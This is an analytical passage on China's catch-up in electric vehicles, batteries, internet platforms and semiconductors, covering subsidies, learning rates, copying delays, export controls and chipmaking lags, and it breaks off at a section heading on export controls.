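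In 2009 the government began trials in which 13 cities, later 25, bought electric buses, taxis and official cars. By the end of 2012 the 25 cities had only about 27,000 electric vehicles between them. Subsidies for private buyers began in 2010, at up to 60,000 yuan per car, and many local governments added their own. Large cities also made drivers enter a lottery or an auction for the right to register a petrol car, while electric cars often got free licence plates.

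Such generous subsidies attracted fraud. In September 2016 the finance ministry named five manufacturers that had improperly claimed about a billion yuan, some of it for vehicles they had never finished. The government had already begun to reduce the subsidies, and it increasingly tied payments to a car's range and the energy its battery could store.

China had 0.3 million electric cars on its roads in 2015 and 4.5 million in 2020, but demand still depended heavily on state support. When the government halved the subsidy in 2019, growth almost stopped, and sales rose only from 1.08 million in 2018 to 1.16 million in 2020. Since then the cars have become cheap enough to sell without the subsidy. The IEA reports that nearly 70 per cent of battery cars sold in China in 2025 cost less than their petrol equivalents before any incentive.

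### Shutting out Korean batteries

LG Chem and Samsung both opened car battery factories in China in 2015. But from January 2016 to June 2019, buyers could get the subsidy only if the battery came from a supplier on an official list, which included only Chinese companies. The share of electric models in China with Chinese batteries rose from under 70 per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affected battery costs through learning by doing, the savings that come with production experience. For battery makers, much of this learning consists of adjusting hundreds of settings until fewer cells are faulty. Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada at first scrapped 80 to 90 per cent of its output, and took years to cut that to 15 per cent.

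The prices carmakers pay for batteries are commercial secrets, so the economists worked backwards from car prices, using data on electric car sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. They estimated the profit each carmaker and battery supplier could add, based on buyers' sensitivity to price, and then worked out what each battery must have cost to make.

They also had to separate the effect of experience on cost from the reverse effect, since a company with low costs sells more batteries and so gains more experience. To do this, they used differences in subsidies between countries. A supplier gained experience faster if its customers happened to sell cars where subsidies were generous, whether or not the supplier was efficient. China's list had a similar effect on the suppliers it favoured.

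Barwick and colleagues found that a supplier's costs fell by 9.2 per cent each time its total past output doubled. This is much lower than solar's learning rate of 24 per cent, partly because the solar figure includes price falls with causes other than experience. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, Stanford University's summary of the study, reports that learning by doing accounted for 42 per cent of the fall in battery costs and industry-wide technical progress for another 34 per cent. It also reports that purchase subsidies would have raised electric car sales by 28 per cent without learning, but that subsidies and learning together raised them by 204 per cent, because each extra sale made later batteries cheaper.

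The list helped Chinese battery companies, but other countries lost an estimated $7.64 billion and Chinese drivers paid more for their cars. If China had introduced the list five years later, when there was less left to learn, it would have harmed China overall.

These figures depend on assumptions about how carmakers and suppliers bargain, and the estimated learning rate was 7.5 per cent in an earlier version of the study. But the direction of the effect is easy to see in the raw data. Outside China, where the list did not apply, the share of electric models with Chinese batteries rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020.

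### Tesla in Shanghai

China treated Tesla quite differently from the Korean battery companies. It let Tesla own its Shanghai factory outright, which no foreign carmaker had been allowed to do before. Construction began in January 2019, and the first cars reached customers within a year. Tesla received $251 million in Chinese grants between 2019 and 2022, according to Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap?*. The factory initially cost about $2 billion, while Tesla's smaller factory near Berlin cost more than $5.5 billion.

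Tesla had no joint venture, so it did not have to teach a Chinese partner anything. Its knowledge spread through local suppliers, which had to meet its standards, and Chinese rivals learned from its cars what buyers would pay for. Altenburg and colleagues add that foreign carmakers had been reluctant to bring their newest technology into joint ventures because they feared losing it, and became more willing to bring it to China once they could own their factories.

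Tesla probably helped Chinese carmakers more than Chinese battery makers. CATL became the world's largest maker of car batteries in 2017, two years before Tesla opened its Shanghai factory, and began supplying Tesla in 2020.

### What the state spent

*The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the American research institute CSIS, gives the best-known estimate of Chinese support for electric vehicles, $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023. The total includes purchase subsidies, exemption from the 10 per cent sales tax, charging infrastructure, research funding and government purchases of electric vehicles. Purchase subsidies and the tax exemption made up most of it.

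CSIS had to estimate much of this. It valued the tax exemption by multiplying sales by an assumed average price, 250,000 yuan for a passenger car, which may well be too high. China's tax authority reported much smaller exemptions for 2022 and 2023, and using its figures for those two years would lower the total to about $191 billion. But CSIS left out cheap loans and land, investments by local governments, and subsidies to battery companies, such as the $809 million CATL received in 2023.

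The total does not measure China's advantage over foreign carmakers, because buyers of Teslas made in Shanghai received the same tax exemption. Rhodium Group estimated that BYD spends $4,700 less per car than Tesla's Chinese operation. Half of the difference, $2,369, comes from making parts that Tesla buys from suppliers, and another $1,719 comes from lower research and administration costs per car. Direct grants and cheap loans account for only about $300.

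That comparison covers only current support. BYD can spread its research costs over more than four million vehicles a year partly because earlier subsidies created a market of that size. State money therefore explains more of BYD's growth than of its current low prices.

### A North American battery made in China

Most electric cars now use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. Researchers at the University of Texas discovered the material in 1995 and licensed it to the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, according to Automotive Industries (2011). LFP is cheap and unlikely to catch fire, but conducts electricity poorly. A thin carbon coating largely solves that problem, and Hydro-Québec and its partners held the patents on the coating.

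North American companies had trouble finding customers. The best-known American manufacturer, A123 Systems, went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese car parts company bought it. In China, the city trials had created demand for cheap and safe bus batteries. KnowMade's *Chinese players are crowding LMFP patent landscape* reports that most patents on this family of materials came from outside China until 2010, and that Chinese applications began to rise steadily around 2012.

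LFP's other weakness is that it stores less energy for its weight. Even now the best LFP cells hold about 205 watt-hours per kilogram, against 265 for the best nickel-based ones. After 2016 China's subsidy rules favoured nickel, because they rewarded batteries that stored more energy. Chinese engineers made up some of the difference by redesigning the battery pack. Manufacturers used to group cells into boxes, called modules, and fit the modules into a pack. CATL introduced a pack without modules in 2019, and BYD followed in 2020 with long, thin cells that also stiffen the pack. Both designs leave more room for cells.

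Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries grew from 6 per cent of the world market for electric car batteries in 2020 to over 55 per cent in 2025. According to the IEA, LFP packs cost over 40 per cent less than nickel-based ones for the same amount of energy. The main LFP patents expired in 2022, according to the law firm Shoosmiths (2025), and this made it easier to sell the batteries abroad.

The technology has since begun to return to North America. In 2023 Ford announced a factory in Michigan that would make LFP batteries under licence from CATL, and LG has moved some of its American production to LFP. Both are vulnerable to supply restrictions because China makes almost all of the materials in an LFP battery. In October 2025 China announced export controls on these materials and on the machinery for making them, then suspended the controls for a year.

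### The industry in 2026

Electric cars made up almost 55 per cent of new car sales in China in 2025, with more than 13 million sold. Chinese factories built 16 million electric cars that year and exported more than 2.5 million, twice as many as the year before.

The home market has since become much weaker. Total car sales in China fell by over 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, while electric car exports rose by over 120 per cent, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). But more than a million electric cars exported from China in the previous 18 months had not yet reached customers.

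BYD sold 4.12 million vehicles in the first 11 months of 2026, down 1.4 per cent, as 凤凰网's *比亚迪11月新能源汽车销量50.02万辆，出口17.28万辆* (2026) reports. But its overseas sales rose by 83 per cent to 1.68 million. ChinaTechNews' *BYD November Sales Top 500,000 Vehicles to Hit Yearly High* (2026) ranks the company fourth among the world's carmakers in the third quarter, up from seventh a year earlier.

A price war has made exports more attractive. BYD cut the price of its Seal saloon from about $30,200 in late 2022 to $24,200 three years later. It also took an average of 155 days to pay its suppliers in 2023–24, compared with about 60 for Tesla, so the suppliers were in effect lending it money.

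Other governments have responded with tariffs. The United States has charged 100 per cent on Chinese electric cars since 2024. The European Union set extra duties the same year, from 7.8 per cent for Tesla's Chinese-made cars to 35.3 per cent for state-owned SAIC's. Canada copied the American tariff but agreed in early 2026 to lower it for about 50,000 cars a year, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on farm products.

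Western carmakers' share of the Chinese market fell from 62 per cent in 2020 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. Some foreign carmakers now depend on Chinese technology and learn from their Chinese partners, reversing the roles in earlier joint ventures. Volkswagen paid $700 million for 4.99 per cent of the Chinese start-up Xpeng and is building cars with its electronics. Toyota's bZ3X, made with a Chinese partner from mostly Chinese parts, sold nearly 70,000 units in its first year.

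### Years with nobody to follow

Chinese companies led in electric buses long before they led in cars. In 2019, 98 per cent of the world's 513,000 electric buses were in China. Shenzhen had electrified its whole fleet of about 17,000 buses by 2017. No foreign city then had a comparable fleet to copy, so Chinese manufacturers had to find out for themselves how batteries aged on different routes and how to charge thousands of buses. The buses also needed state subsidies. An electric bus in Shenzhen cost 21 per cent more over its lifetime than a diesel one, and until 2016 the city covered half the purchase price.

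No foreign company has been ahead of Chinese companies in LFP batteries since about 2019, when CATL began building battery packs without modules. Chinese companies have since brought out the first car with a sodium-ion battery, which needs no lithium and works well in extreme cold, though it stores less energy than LFP. In March 2025 BYD introduced cars that can charge at one megawatt, several times the power of most fast chargers. BYD said five minutes of charging would add about 400 km of range.

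Tesla was the last clear leader in complete electric cars, and Chinese companies had probably caught up by about 2023. Tesla still made the world's best-selling battery car in 2025, so Chinese carmakers have a strong rival to watch. It is also unclear who will lead the next large change in batteries. Solid-state batteries replace the flammable liquid inside a cell with a solid, and Toyota, Samsung and BYD all plan to sell them in cars within a few years.

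Chinese battery prices have kept falling even though Chinese firms have had no cheaper foreign producer to imitate. Packs in China cost 20 per cent less than in North America in 2022 and 30 per cent less in 2025, so Chinese prices fell about 4 percentage points a year faster. Losses among Chinese suppliers of battery materials explain part of this faster decline but probably not all of it, since the battery maker CATL earned an operating margin of 18 per cent in 2025.

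This is stronger evidence of a high own-innovation rate than the record in trains, because the frontier was moving fast. The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,160 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $137 in 2020, or about 19 per cent a year. A company can also learn by making and selling its product, without a leader to copy. But the battery chemistry that Chinese engineers improved came from Texas, and Tesla had already shown that people would buy electric cars for pleasure as well as economy. Nobody had shown that electric buses would be profitable, so progress there depended on a government willing to lose money for years.

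### How long it took

| Milestone | Approximate date | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2008 | BYD sells a plug-in hybrid based on its F3, a petrol car that closely resembled the Toyota Corolla |
| Home-market majority | Early 2010s for electric cars, 2023 for all cars | Chinese brands dominate electric sales from the start and later pass half of the whole market |
| Parity | 2020 | Tesla begins using CATL batteries |
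| Leadership | 2023 | Ford licenses CATL's technology and Volkswagen buys into Xpeng |

China took 12 years from BYD's first plug-in car to reach parity and 15 to lead, or 19 and 22 years counting from the research programme of 2001. Market leadership could be dated to 2015, when China became the largest market for electric cars, to 2017, when CATL became the largest battery maker, or to as late as 2025, when BYD passed Tesla in annual sales of battery cars.

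The measured length of China's catch-up depends more on the starting point in cars than in other industries. China took almost 40 years to lead in cars if we count from the first foreign joint venture in 1984. It spent more than half of that time trying to master the combustion engine, and its most successful carmaker stopped selling cars powered only by combustion engines in 2022.

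## Internet platforms, from copied business models to original ones

Consumer internet companies resemble AI companies more than train or battery makers do. They make software, private investors finance most of them, and anyone can study a new product by using it. A Chinese founder could therefore copy an American website without a licence, a joint venture or an equipment supplier. Within about fifteen years, Chinese companies were launching products that American companies later copied, though much of the underlying software still came from abroad.

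### Copies and their delays

An Israeli company released ICQ, one of the first popular instant messengers, in November 1996, and America Online (AOL) later bought it. Tencent, then a small company in Shenzhen, launched its own messenger in February 1999 and called it OICQ. AOL objected to two web addresses that used the name. In the National Arbitration Forum's *America Online, Inc. vs. Tencent Communications Corp* (2000), the arbitrator found that Tencent had registered them in bad faith and ordered it to hand them over. But Tencent already had 2.5 million users by its own count, while AOL had only recently introduced ICQ in Chinese. Tencent kept running its messenger under a new name, QQ.

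Other copies followed:

| Original | Chinese product | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| eBay, September 1995 | Taobao, May 2003 | 92 months |
| ICQ, November 1996 | QQ, February 1999 | 27 months |
| Facebook, February 2004 | Xiaonei (later Renren), December 2005 | 22 months |
| Twitter, July 2006 | Fanfou, May 2007 | 10 months |
| Twitter, July 2006 | Sina Weibo, August 2009 | 37 months |
| Groupon, November 2008 | Meituan, March 2010 | 16 months |
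| Kik, October 2010 | WeChat, January 2011 | 3 months |

The median delay before a Chinese company launched something similar was 22 months, though the copy may have taken much longer to become as good as the original. Founders spent most of the delay waiting to see whether an idea was worth copying. Little of it was spent mastering the technology, since a small team could build a basic version of most of these sites in months.

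The earliest Chinese copy of a foreign platform often lost to a later one. EachNet, a Shanghai company, began imitating eBay in August 1999, nearly four years before Taobao launched. Fanfou had a two-year start on Sina Weibo, but the authorities closed it after riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, and Sina launched Weibo the following month.

Some Chinese platforms were wrongly described as copies. People often called the video site Tudou a Chinese YouTube, but it opened in April 2005, the same month YouTube's founders uploaded their first video. TechNode's *Comments and Reviews on Chinese Groupon Services* (2010) argued that group buying was not entirely new to China.

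### Copying as training

Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's Chinese business before becoming a venture capitalist, gave the best-known defence of copying in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). In an interview with Elstrom (2018), *The race for AI supremacy*, he called copying "the best training ever". He said most copycats fail because they never learn to build a good product, but those who learn from their first attempt can become formidable.

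His main example was Wang Xing, who founded Xiaonei, Fanfou and Meituan as copies of Facebook, Twitter and Groupon. By June 2010, Meituan had more than 100 Chinese rivals in group buying. According to VentureBeat, it finished 2011 as the largest by revenue. It then moved into food delivery. Kai-Fu Lee credited Meituan with software that organised couriers so efficiently that a delivery cost well under a dollar, and Groupon never built anything comparable.

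Wang's career shows that a copier can become an innovator, but Kai-Fu Lee chose him from thousands of founders, most of whom failed. The economist Preston McAfee, who had worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, agreed that every developing country starts by copying. But in *Review of AI Superpowers*, he objected to the book's admiration for "gladiatorial" competition, in which companies used fraud and dirty tricks against one another. He thought this would produce dishonest companies rather than strong ones.

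In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding praised Kai-Fu Lee's account of Chinese internet companies but disputed the forecast he drew from it. Lee believed that the main discoveries in AI had already happened, so the advantage would pass to countries with plenty of data and competent engineers. They replied that AI was still advancing through research innovations, and that even Lee conceded America's lead in research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, his forecast looked poor. In January 2025, shortly before DeepSeek released R1, a profile in The Wire China quoted several people who thought he had been wrong or at least premature.

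### Why American platforms lost in China

China blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google closed its mainland search site in 2010 rather than continue to censor it. Batson (2015), in *Can a closed internet be good industrial policy?*, took seriously the argument that blocking had given China an internet industry it would otherwise have lacked. India, which has a similarly large population, did not block the American platforms, and Indians mostly use WhatsApp, YouTube and Instagram.

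Blocking also hurt Chinese research. *Damocles's Switchboard* finds that after China tightened its internet controls in 2014, Chinese companies that rely heavily on data gained 26 per cent in revenue over other Chinese companies, but the quality of Chinese research fell by 22 per cent relative to American research. In terms of the catch-up model, a policy that protects the home market can reduce φ, the rate at which a country learns from the leader.

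Protection explains much less in online shopping and transport, where China did not block the American companies. eBay bought EachNet and began with most of the Chinese market. Taobao then let people sell for free, and its payment service, Alipay, held the buyer's money until the goods arrived, which mattered because strangers had little reason to trust each other. eBay closed its Chinese site in December 2006. Groupon also failed in China, even with Tencent as its partner, and Uber sold its Chinese business to a local rival, Didi, in 2016.

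McAfee thought protection was the better explanation because companies such as eBay and Uber had succeeded everywhere except China, while Chinese platforms had done badly abroad. This overstated the American record, since eBay had left Japan in 2002 and Uber sold its South East Asian business to a local company in 2018. Chinese platforms have since done much better abroad, and TikTok passed a billion monthly users in 2021.

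The size of the home market also helped. China had 649 million internet users in 2015, according to Singapore Management University, and more than 800 million by 2018, according to Fortune (2018). Many of these users had never owned a credit card, so companies offering payment by phone had no strong rival to displace. This gave them a window of opportunity, much as batteries did for carmakers.

Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies that may grow quickly, paid for most of the experiments. *Appropriate Entrepreneurship?* (Lerner, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that China's share of the world's venture investment rose from 0.27 per cent in 2001 to an average of 22 per cent from 2014 to 2021. Four of the five most active Chinese venture groups had an American parent or co-manager, and all five had a founder who had studied and worked in the United States. Government funds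 supplied only about 19 per cent of the money that venture-backed companies raised between 2010 and 2023.

These investors also encouraged copying. Untested businesses are hard to judge, so venture capitalists look for start-ups that resemble an earlier success, and until the 2010s nearly all the successes were American. Copying an established American model therefore helped Chinese founders raise money as well as design a product.

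### Chinese originals

WeChat started as a messaging app. Tencent added payments in August 2013, and in January 2017 it introduced mini-programs, small apps that open inside WeChat without installation. A user could order a meal, hail a taxi or pay a gas bill without leaving WeChat. About 400 million people used mini-programs every day by 2020.

ByteDance launched the short-video app Douyin in September 2016 and TikTok, its version for other countries, a year later. Facebook and Twitter had mostly shown people posts from accounts they chose to follow. Douyin shows one video at a time, which can come from any account, and selects it by predicting what the user will want to see. Since the video fills the screen, the app can record exactly how long the user watches before swiping, so it can infer their tastes quickly even if they follow nobody.

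Pinduoduo, founded in 2015, offered lower prices to shoppers who persuaded friends to buy the same item. It concentrated on cheap goods and on smaller cities that its rivals had neglected, much as Huawei had started with villages. Its parent company opened Temu in the United States in September 2022, shipping cheap goods directly from Chinese suppliers.

Lerner and colleagues describe many such products as "recombinant innovations", meaning new combinations of existing ideas. Pinduoduo drew on group buying, and Douyin closely resembled Musical.ly, an earlier Shanghai app popular with American teenagers, which ByteDance bought in 2017. Much the same is true of Facebook, which was not the first social network.

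Entrepreneurs in other countries soon used the Chinese companies as models. An Indonesian start-up called itself "Pinduoduo for Indonesia", and the Indian payments company PhonePe tried to emulate WeChat. Lerner and colleagues estimate that China's rise increased venture activity in other emerging markets by 42 per cent, mostly in places and industries with conditions similar to China's.

### American companies copy back

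American companies have copied Chinese products after delays much like those in the other direction:

| Chinese original | American product | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mobike (bicycles without docking stations), April 2016 | LimeBike, June 2017 | 14 months |
| Douyin, September 2016 | Facebook's Lasso, November 2018 | 26 months |
| Douyin, September 2016 | Instagram Reels, August 2020 | 47 months |
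| Douyin, September 2016 | YouTube Shorts, September 2020 | 48 months |
| Temu, September 2022 | Amazon Haul, November 2024 | 26 months |

The delays in short video would be a year shorter if measured from TikTok's release outside China. Facebook shut Lasso, its first attempt, after less than two years. Reels and Shorts did much better, partly because Instagram and YouTube already had enormous audiences. India's ban on TikTok in June 2020 also helped. Instagram began testing Reels there within days, and YouTube chose India for the first trial of Shorts. This gave the American copies a large market where TikTok was blocked, just as Renren and Weibo had benefited when China blocked Facebook and Twitter.

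Amazon Haul obviously resembles Temu. It sells goods for $20 or less and, like Temu, asked customers to wait a week or two for delivery. WeChat's influence is harder to trace. Apple introduced something similar to WeChat's mini-programs in 2020, but Google had announced its own version for Android phones in May 2016, before WeChat released mini-programs. However, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2019 that he wished he had taken advice four years earlier to learn from WeChat.

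### New products on older technology

A product or business model can be original without containing new technology. Pinduoduo changed how people shop without a new kind of computer or program. The QR codes that Chinese shoppers scan to pay came from a Japanese car-parts company in 1994, and American researchers developed automated recommendation systems in the early 1990s.

The layers beneath the apps stayed largely American:

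- **Operating systems.** WeChat and Douyin grew up on Apple's iOS and Google's Android. In 2024 Huawei released a version of its HarmonyOS that no longer runs Android apps, but few people outside China use it.
- **Cloud software.** Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, three years before Alibaba started its cloud business. Google's engineers wrote Kubernetes, the standard program for running software across many servers.
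- **Programming tools.** Chinese programmers commonly write in languages from American companies, such as Java and Go, and use Microsoft's code editor.

Much of this software is open source, meaning anyone may use and change it for free. Chinese companies therefore had little reason to write their own, and their dependence on it is weak evidence that they couldn't have.

When Chinese internet companies had a reason to develop their own underlying technology, they sometimes succeeded. Alibaba found American databases too expensive for the huge number of orders it handled, so its engineers developed one called OceanBase. In 2019 OceanBase roughly doubled the record that the American company Oracle had held since 2010 in a standard test of database speed. ByteDance's recommendation system is another technical success. In August 2020, while the American government was trying to force a sale of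 TikTok, China added this kind of technology to its list of restricted exports.

Chinese companies clearly had a substantial own-innovation rate, λ, in consumer products by the late 2010s. The evidence for λ in the underlying software is much weaker. WeChat and Douyin would probably have developed much as they did even if American companies had stopped inventing new apps in 2013. But if American work on smartphones and cloud computing had stopped in 2003, Chinese companies would have had to build far more themselves.

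### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alipay's owner, two days before it was due to raise more than $34 billion. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its market power, and Meituan 3.4 billion yuan that October. They removed Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

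Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. The crackdown was only one cause. Pinduoduo was also taking Alibaba's customers, and pandemic lockdowns were hurting the whole economy. Lerner and colleagues offer better evidence of the harm such policies can do. They compared industries across the 2000s and 2010s and found that government restrictions on particular industries, such as limits on private access to weather data, reduced investment and the number of new firms.

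Chinese companies kept launching new products after the crackdown began, such as Temu in 2022. But the crackdown gave investors a reason to avoid consumer internet companies, and officials openly preferred that they invest in chips and other advanced manufacturing.

### How long it took

| Milestone | Approximate date | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1999 | Tencent launches QQ |
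| Home-market majority | About 2006 | Chinese companies lead in messaging, search and shopping, and eBay closes its site |
| Parity | 2013 | WeChat adds payments, which American messaging apps still lack |
| Leadership | 2018–20, in short video | Facebook and YouTube copy Douyin and TikTok |

China took about 14 years to reach parity and about 20 to lead. Parity is a matter of judgement because apps have no performance measure equivalent to a train's top speed or a solar cell's efficiency.

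Chinese platforms also lead only in certain products. No Chinese company rivals Google in search outside China, and American platforms still earn far more abroad than Chinese ones. ByteDance's revenue was about $155 billion in 2024, according to press reports, nearly as much as Meta's $165 billion. But roughly three-quarters of it came from China, where Meta's Facebook and Instagram are blocked.

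## Semiconductors, where catching up has been slowest

Chinese companies eventually matched the best foreign product in the other five industries, but in advanced chips they are still behind after more than thirty years of trying. In *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, VerWey (2019) traced state planning for chips back to the 1950s and expected the latest plans to miss their aims too.

### Chips and the machines that print them

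A chip is a piece of silicon with up to tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny switches for electric current. Logic chips calculate, and memory chips store data. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design chips with specialised software, most of it American, and pay a factory called a foundry to make them. The foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer of silicon, which takes a thousand or more steps and about three months. The wafer is then cut into pieces called dies. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's largest is SMIC in Shanghai.

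The hardest machines to build are for lithography, which prints the pattern of each layer by shining light onto a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

R = kW/N

where W is the wavelength of the light, N measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm), with a film of water under the lens that raises N to 1.35. This "immersion" method prints features down to about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm with N at 0.33, which gives about 12 nm.

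Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. ASML began work on EUV in the 1990s, and foundries first used it in volume around 2019.

A foundry without EUV can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error. Foundries name their processes after lengths such as 7 nm. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, but it no longer matches the size of any part of the chip.

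AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung in Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

### State projects and a private foundry

In 1990 the government launched Project 908 to build a modern chip plant at Huajing, a state company in Wuxi. Officials spent years approving the money and licensing an American process. By the time the plant opened in 1997, its technology was at least two generations out of date, and it made only about 800 wafers a month.

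Project 909 moved faster. A new state company, Hua Hong, formed a joint venture with NEC of Japan in 1997 and was producing memory chips in Shanghai by 1999, using a process about four years old. Memory prices collapsed in 2001, and after heavy losses Hua Hong became a foundry.

Richard Chang, a Taiwanese-American engineer who had spent 20 years at Texas Instruments, founded SMIC in 2000. South China Morning Post's *China's chip champion* reports that SMIC recruited many of its engineers and senior managers from Taiwan, especially from TSMC. They brought experience that SMIC could not buy from machine suppliers. The hiring also led to lawsuits from TSMC, which accused SMIC of stealing trade secrets. SMIC paid $175 million to settle in 2005. After losing a second case in 2009, it agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC a stake in the company, and Chang resigned.

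### The national fund

In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for chips, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second round followed in 2019. Index.vn's *China's semiconductor policy spending about 36 times that of the United States* puts the third round, in May 2024, at about $47.5 billion. Citing CSIS figures, it also ranks China first in government spending on chips from 2014 to 2023, ahead of South Korea at about $55 billion. Yet Chinese companies had only about 4.5 per cent of the world market.

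China aimed to make 40 per cent of the chips it used by 2020. A chapter published by the Hoover Institution in 2023 put the output of Chinese-owned companies at 6.6 per cent of the country's consumption, and attributed their poor profits to inefficiency, corruption, predatory pricing and the cost of foreign licences.

In mid-2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of the fund's president, the former head of the company that managed it, and the minister of industry. Investigators also detained Zhao Weiguo, who had run Tsinghua Unigroup, a large chip group that had defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

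Local governments were even easier to fool. In 2017 a district of Wuhan backed a new company, HSMC, that promised to spend 128 billion yuan and make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. Its founders had no track record in the industry, and the private partner that was supposed to own 90 per cent of the company never paid in its capital. HSMC did hire a former head of research at TSMC and buy an ASML machine, but in early 2020 it pledged the machine, still unused, to a bank as collateral for a loan. The city took over HSMC later that year, and the company dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made a chip.

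The fund had successes too. It helped start YMTC, a Wuhan company that makes flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones. In 2022 YMTC was among the first companies to sell flash chips with more than 200 layers. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by adding layers, so they need the finest lithography much less than logic foundries do.

### Cut off from 2019

The American restrictions on Huawei in May 2019 shocked companies well beyond telecommunications. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) describes them as the moment many Chinese technology companies first understood that a single chip could become an insurmountable barrier. That year the Dutch government, under American pressure, also held back an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered.

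In 2020 TSMC had to stop making chips for Huawei. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and the Netherlands and Japan soon limited their own exports of these machines. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024.

SMIC nevertheless produced a 7 nm processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in August 2023. SMIC made the chip using DUV machines with repeated exposures. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips the same way in 2018, so SMIC knew that the method worked. SMIC's research chief, Liang Mong Song, was also a former TSMC engineer.

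SMIC's newest process, N+3, is more original. Epoch AI estimates its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly higher than TSMC or Intel achieved in mass production without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. This is some evidence of independent innovation, although the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips reaches 224 million.

### A lag that has grown

TSMC and SMIC reached successive processes at roughly these dates:

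| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 2002 | 3 years |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |

SMIC had been making simpler 7 nm chips for bitcoin mining since 2021, and counting those would shorten the last lag to three years. But TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocked headlines about a breakthrough with SMIC's N+3 process, because it estimated that SMIC had fallen from four years behind in 2023 to six.

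China is closer to catching up in chip design than in manufacturing. ITIF estimated in 2024 that it was two years behind in designing logic chips and five years behind in manufacturing them, according to Evertiq. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI puts Chinese suppliers two generations behind, or about four years.

The widest gap is in lithography. An analyst quoted in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) said that the best Chinese machinery could then make only 28 nm chips. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, for limited commercial deployment according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). ASML had sold such machines for volume production since about 2006, so the lag is roughly 20 years.

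China has no EUV machine in production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited a light source, one part of such a machine, with about 90 per cent Chinese components. Its output is just over 15 watts, whereas ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). All else equal, a 15-watt source takes about 17 times as long to expose a wafer as a 250-watt one. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that exhibition staff told reporters mass production was three to five years away. Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

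### Why money and demand were not enough

Chipmaking depends on experience to an unusual degree. If a process has 1,000 steps and a die survives each one 99.9 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of dies survive them all. Size makes this worse. With D defects per square millimetre scattered at random, the share of working dies of area A is about

Y = e^(−DA)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of these chips work, the factory's defect rate is about 0.0026 per square millimetre, and only 12 per cent of the 800-square-millimetre AI chips it made would work. Engineers raise the share of working chips by tracing one fault after another, and they write little of what they learn into patents or manuals. A solar company could buy a complete production line and start making saleable panels, but a chipmaker with the same machines as TSMC would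 still have years of this work ahead.

The leading foreign chipmakers also kept improving. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 41 per cent a year, while the top speed of foreign trains rose by less than half a per cent a year. A plant that took seven years to open, as Huajing's did, was bound to be obsolete by the time it did. Chinese spending also looks less impressive next to that of the leaders, since TSMC alone invested about $41 billion in 2025, not much less than the Big Fund's entire third round.

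No country makes advanced chips alone. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, including German makers of its mirrors and lasers, and Japanese companies dominate the market for light-sensitive coatings. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that even America's lead in AI chips relies on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe. China is trying to make advanced chips on its own, which the United States has never done.

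China's huge demand for chips did little to help Chinese suppliers before 2019, because phone makers competing with Apple or Samsung wanted the best chips available and could buy them abroad.

### Do export controls hold China back?

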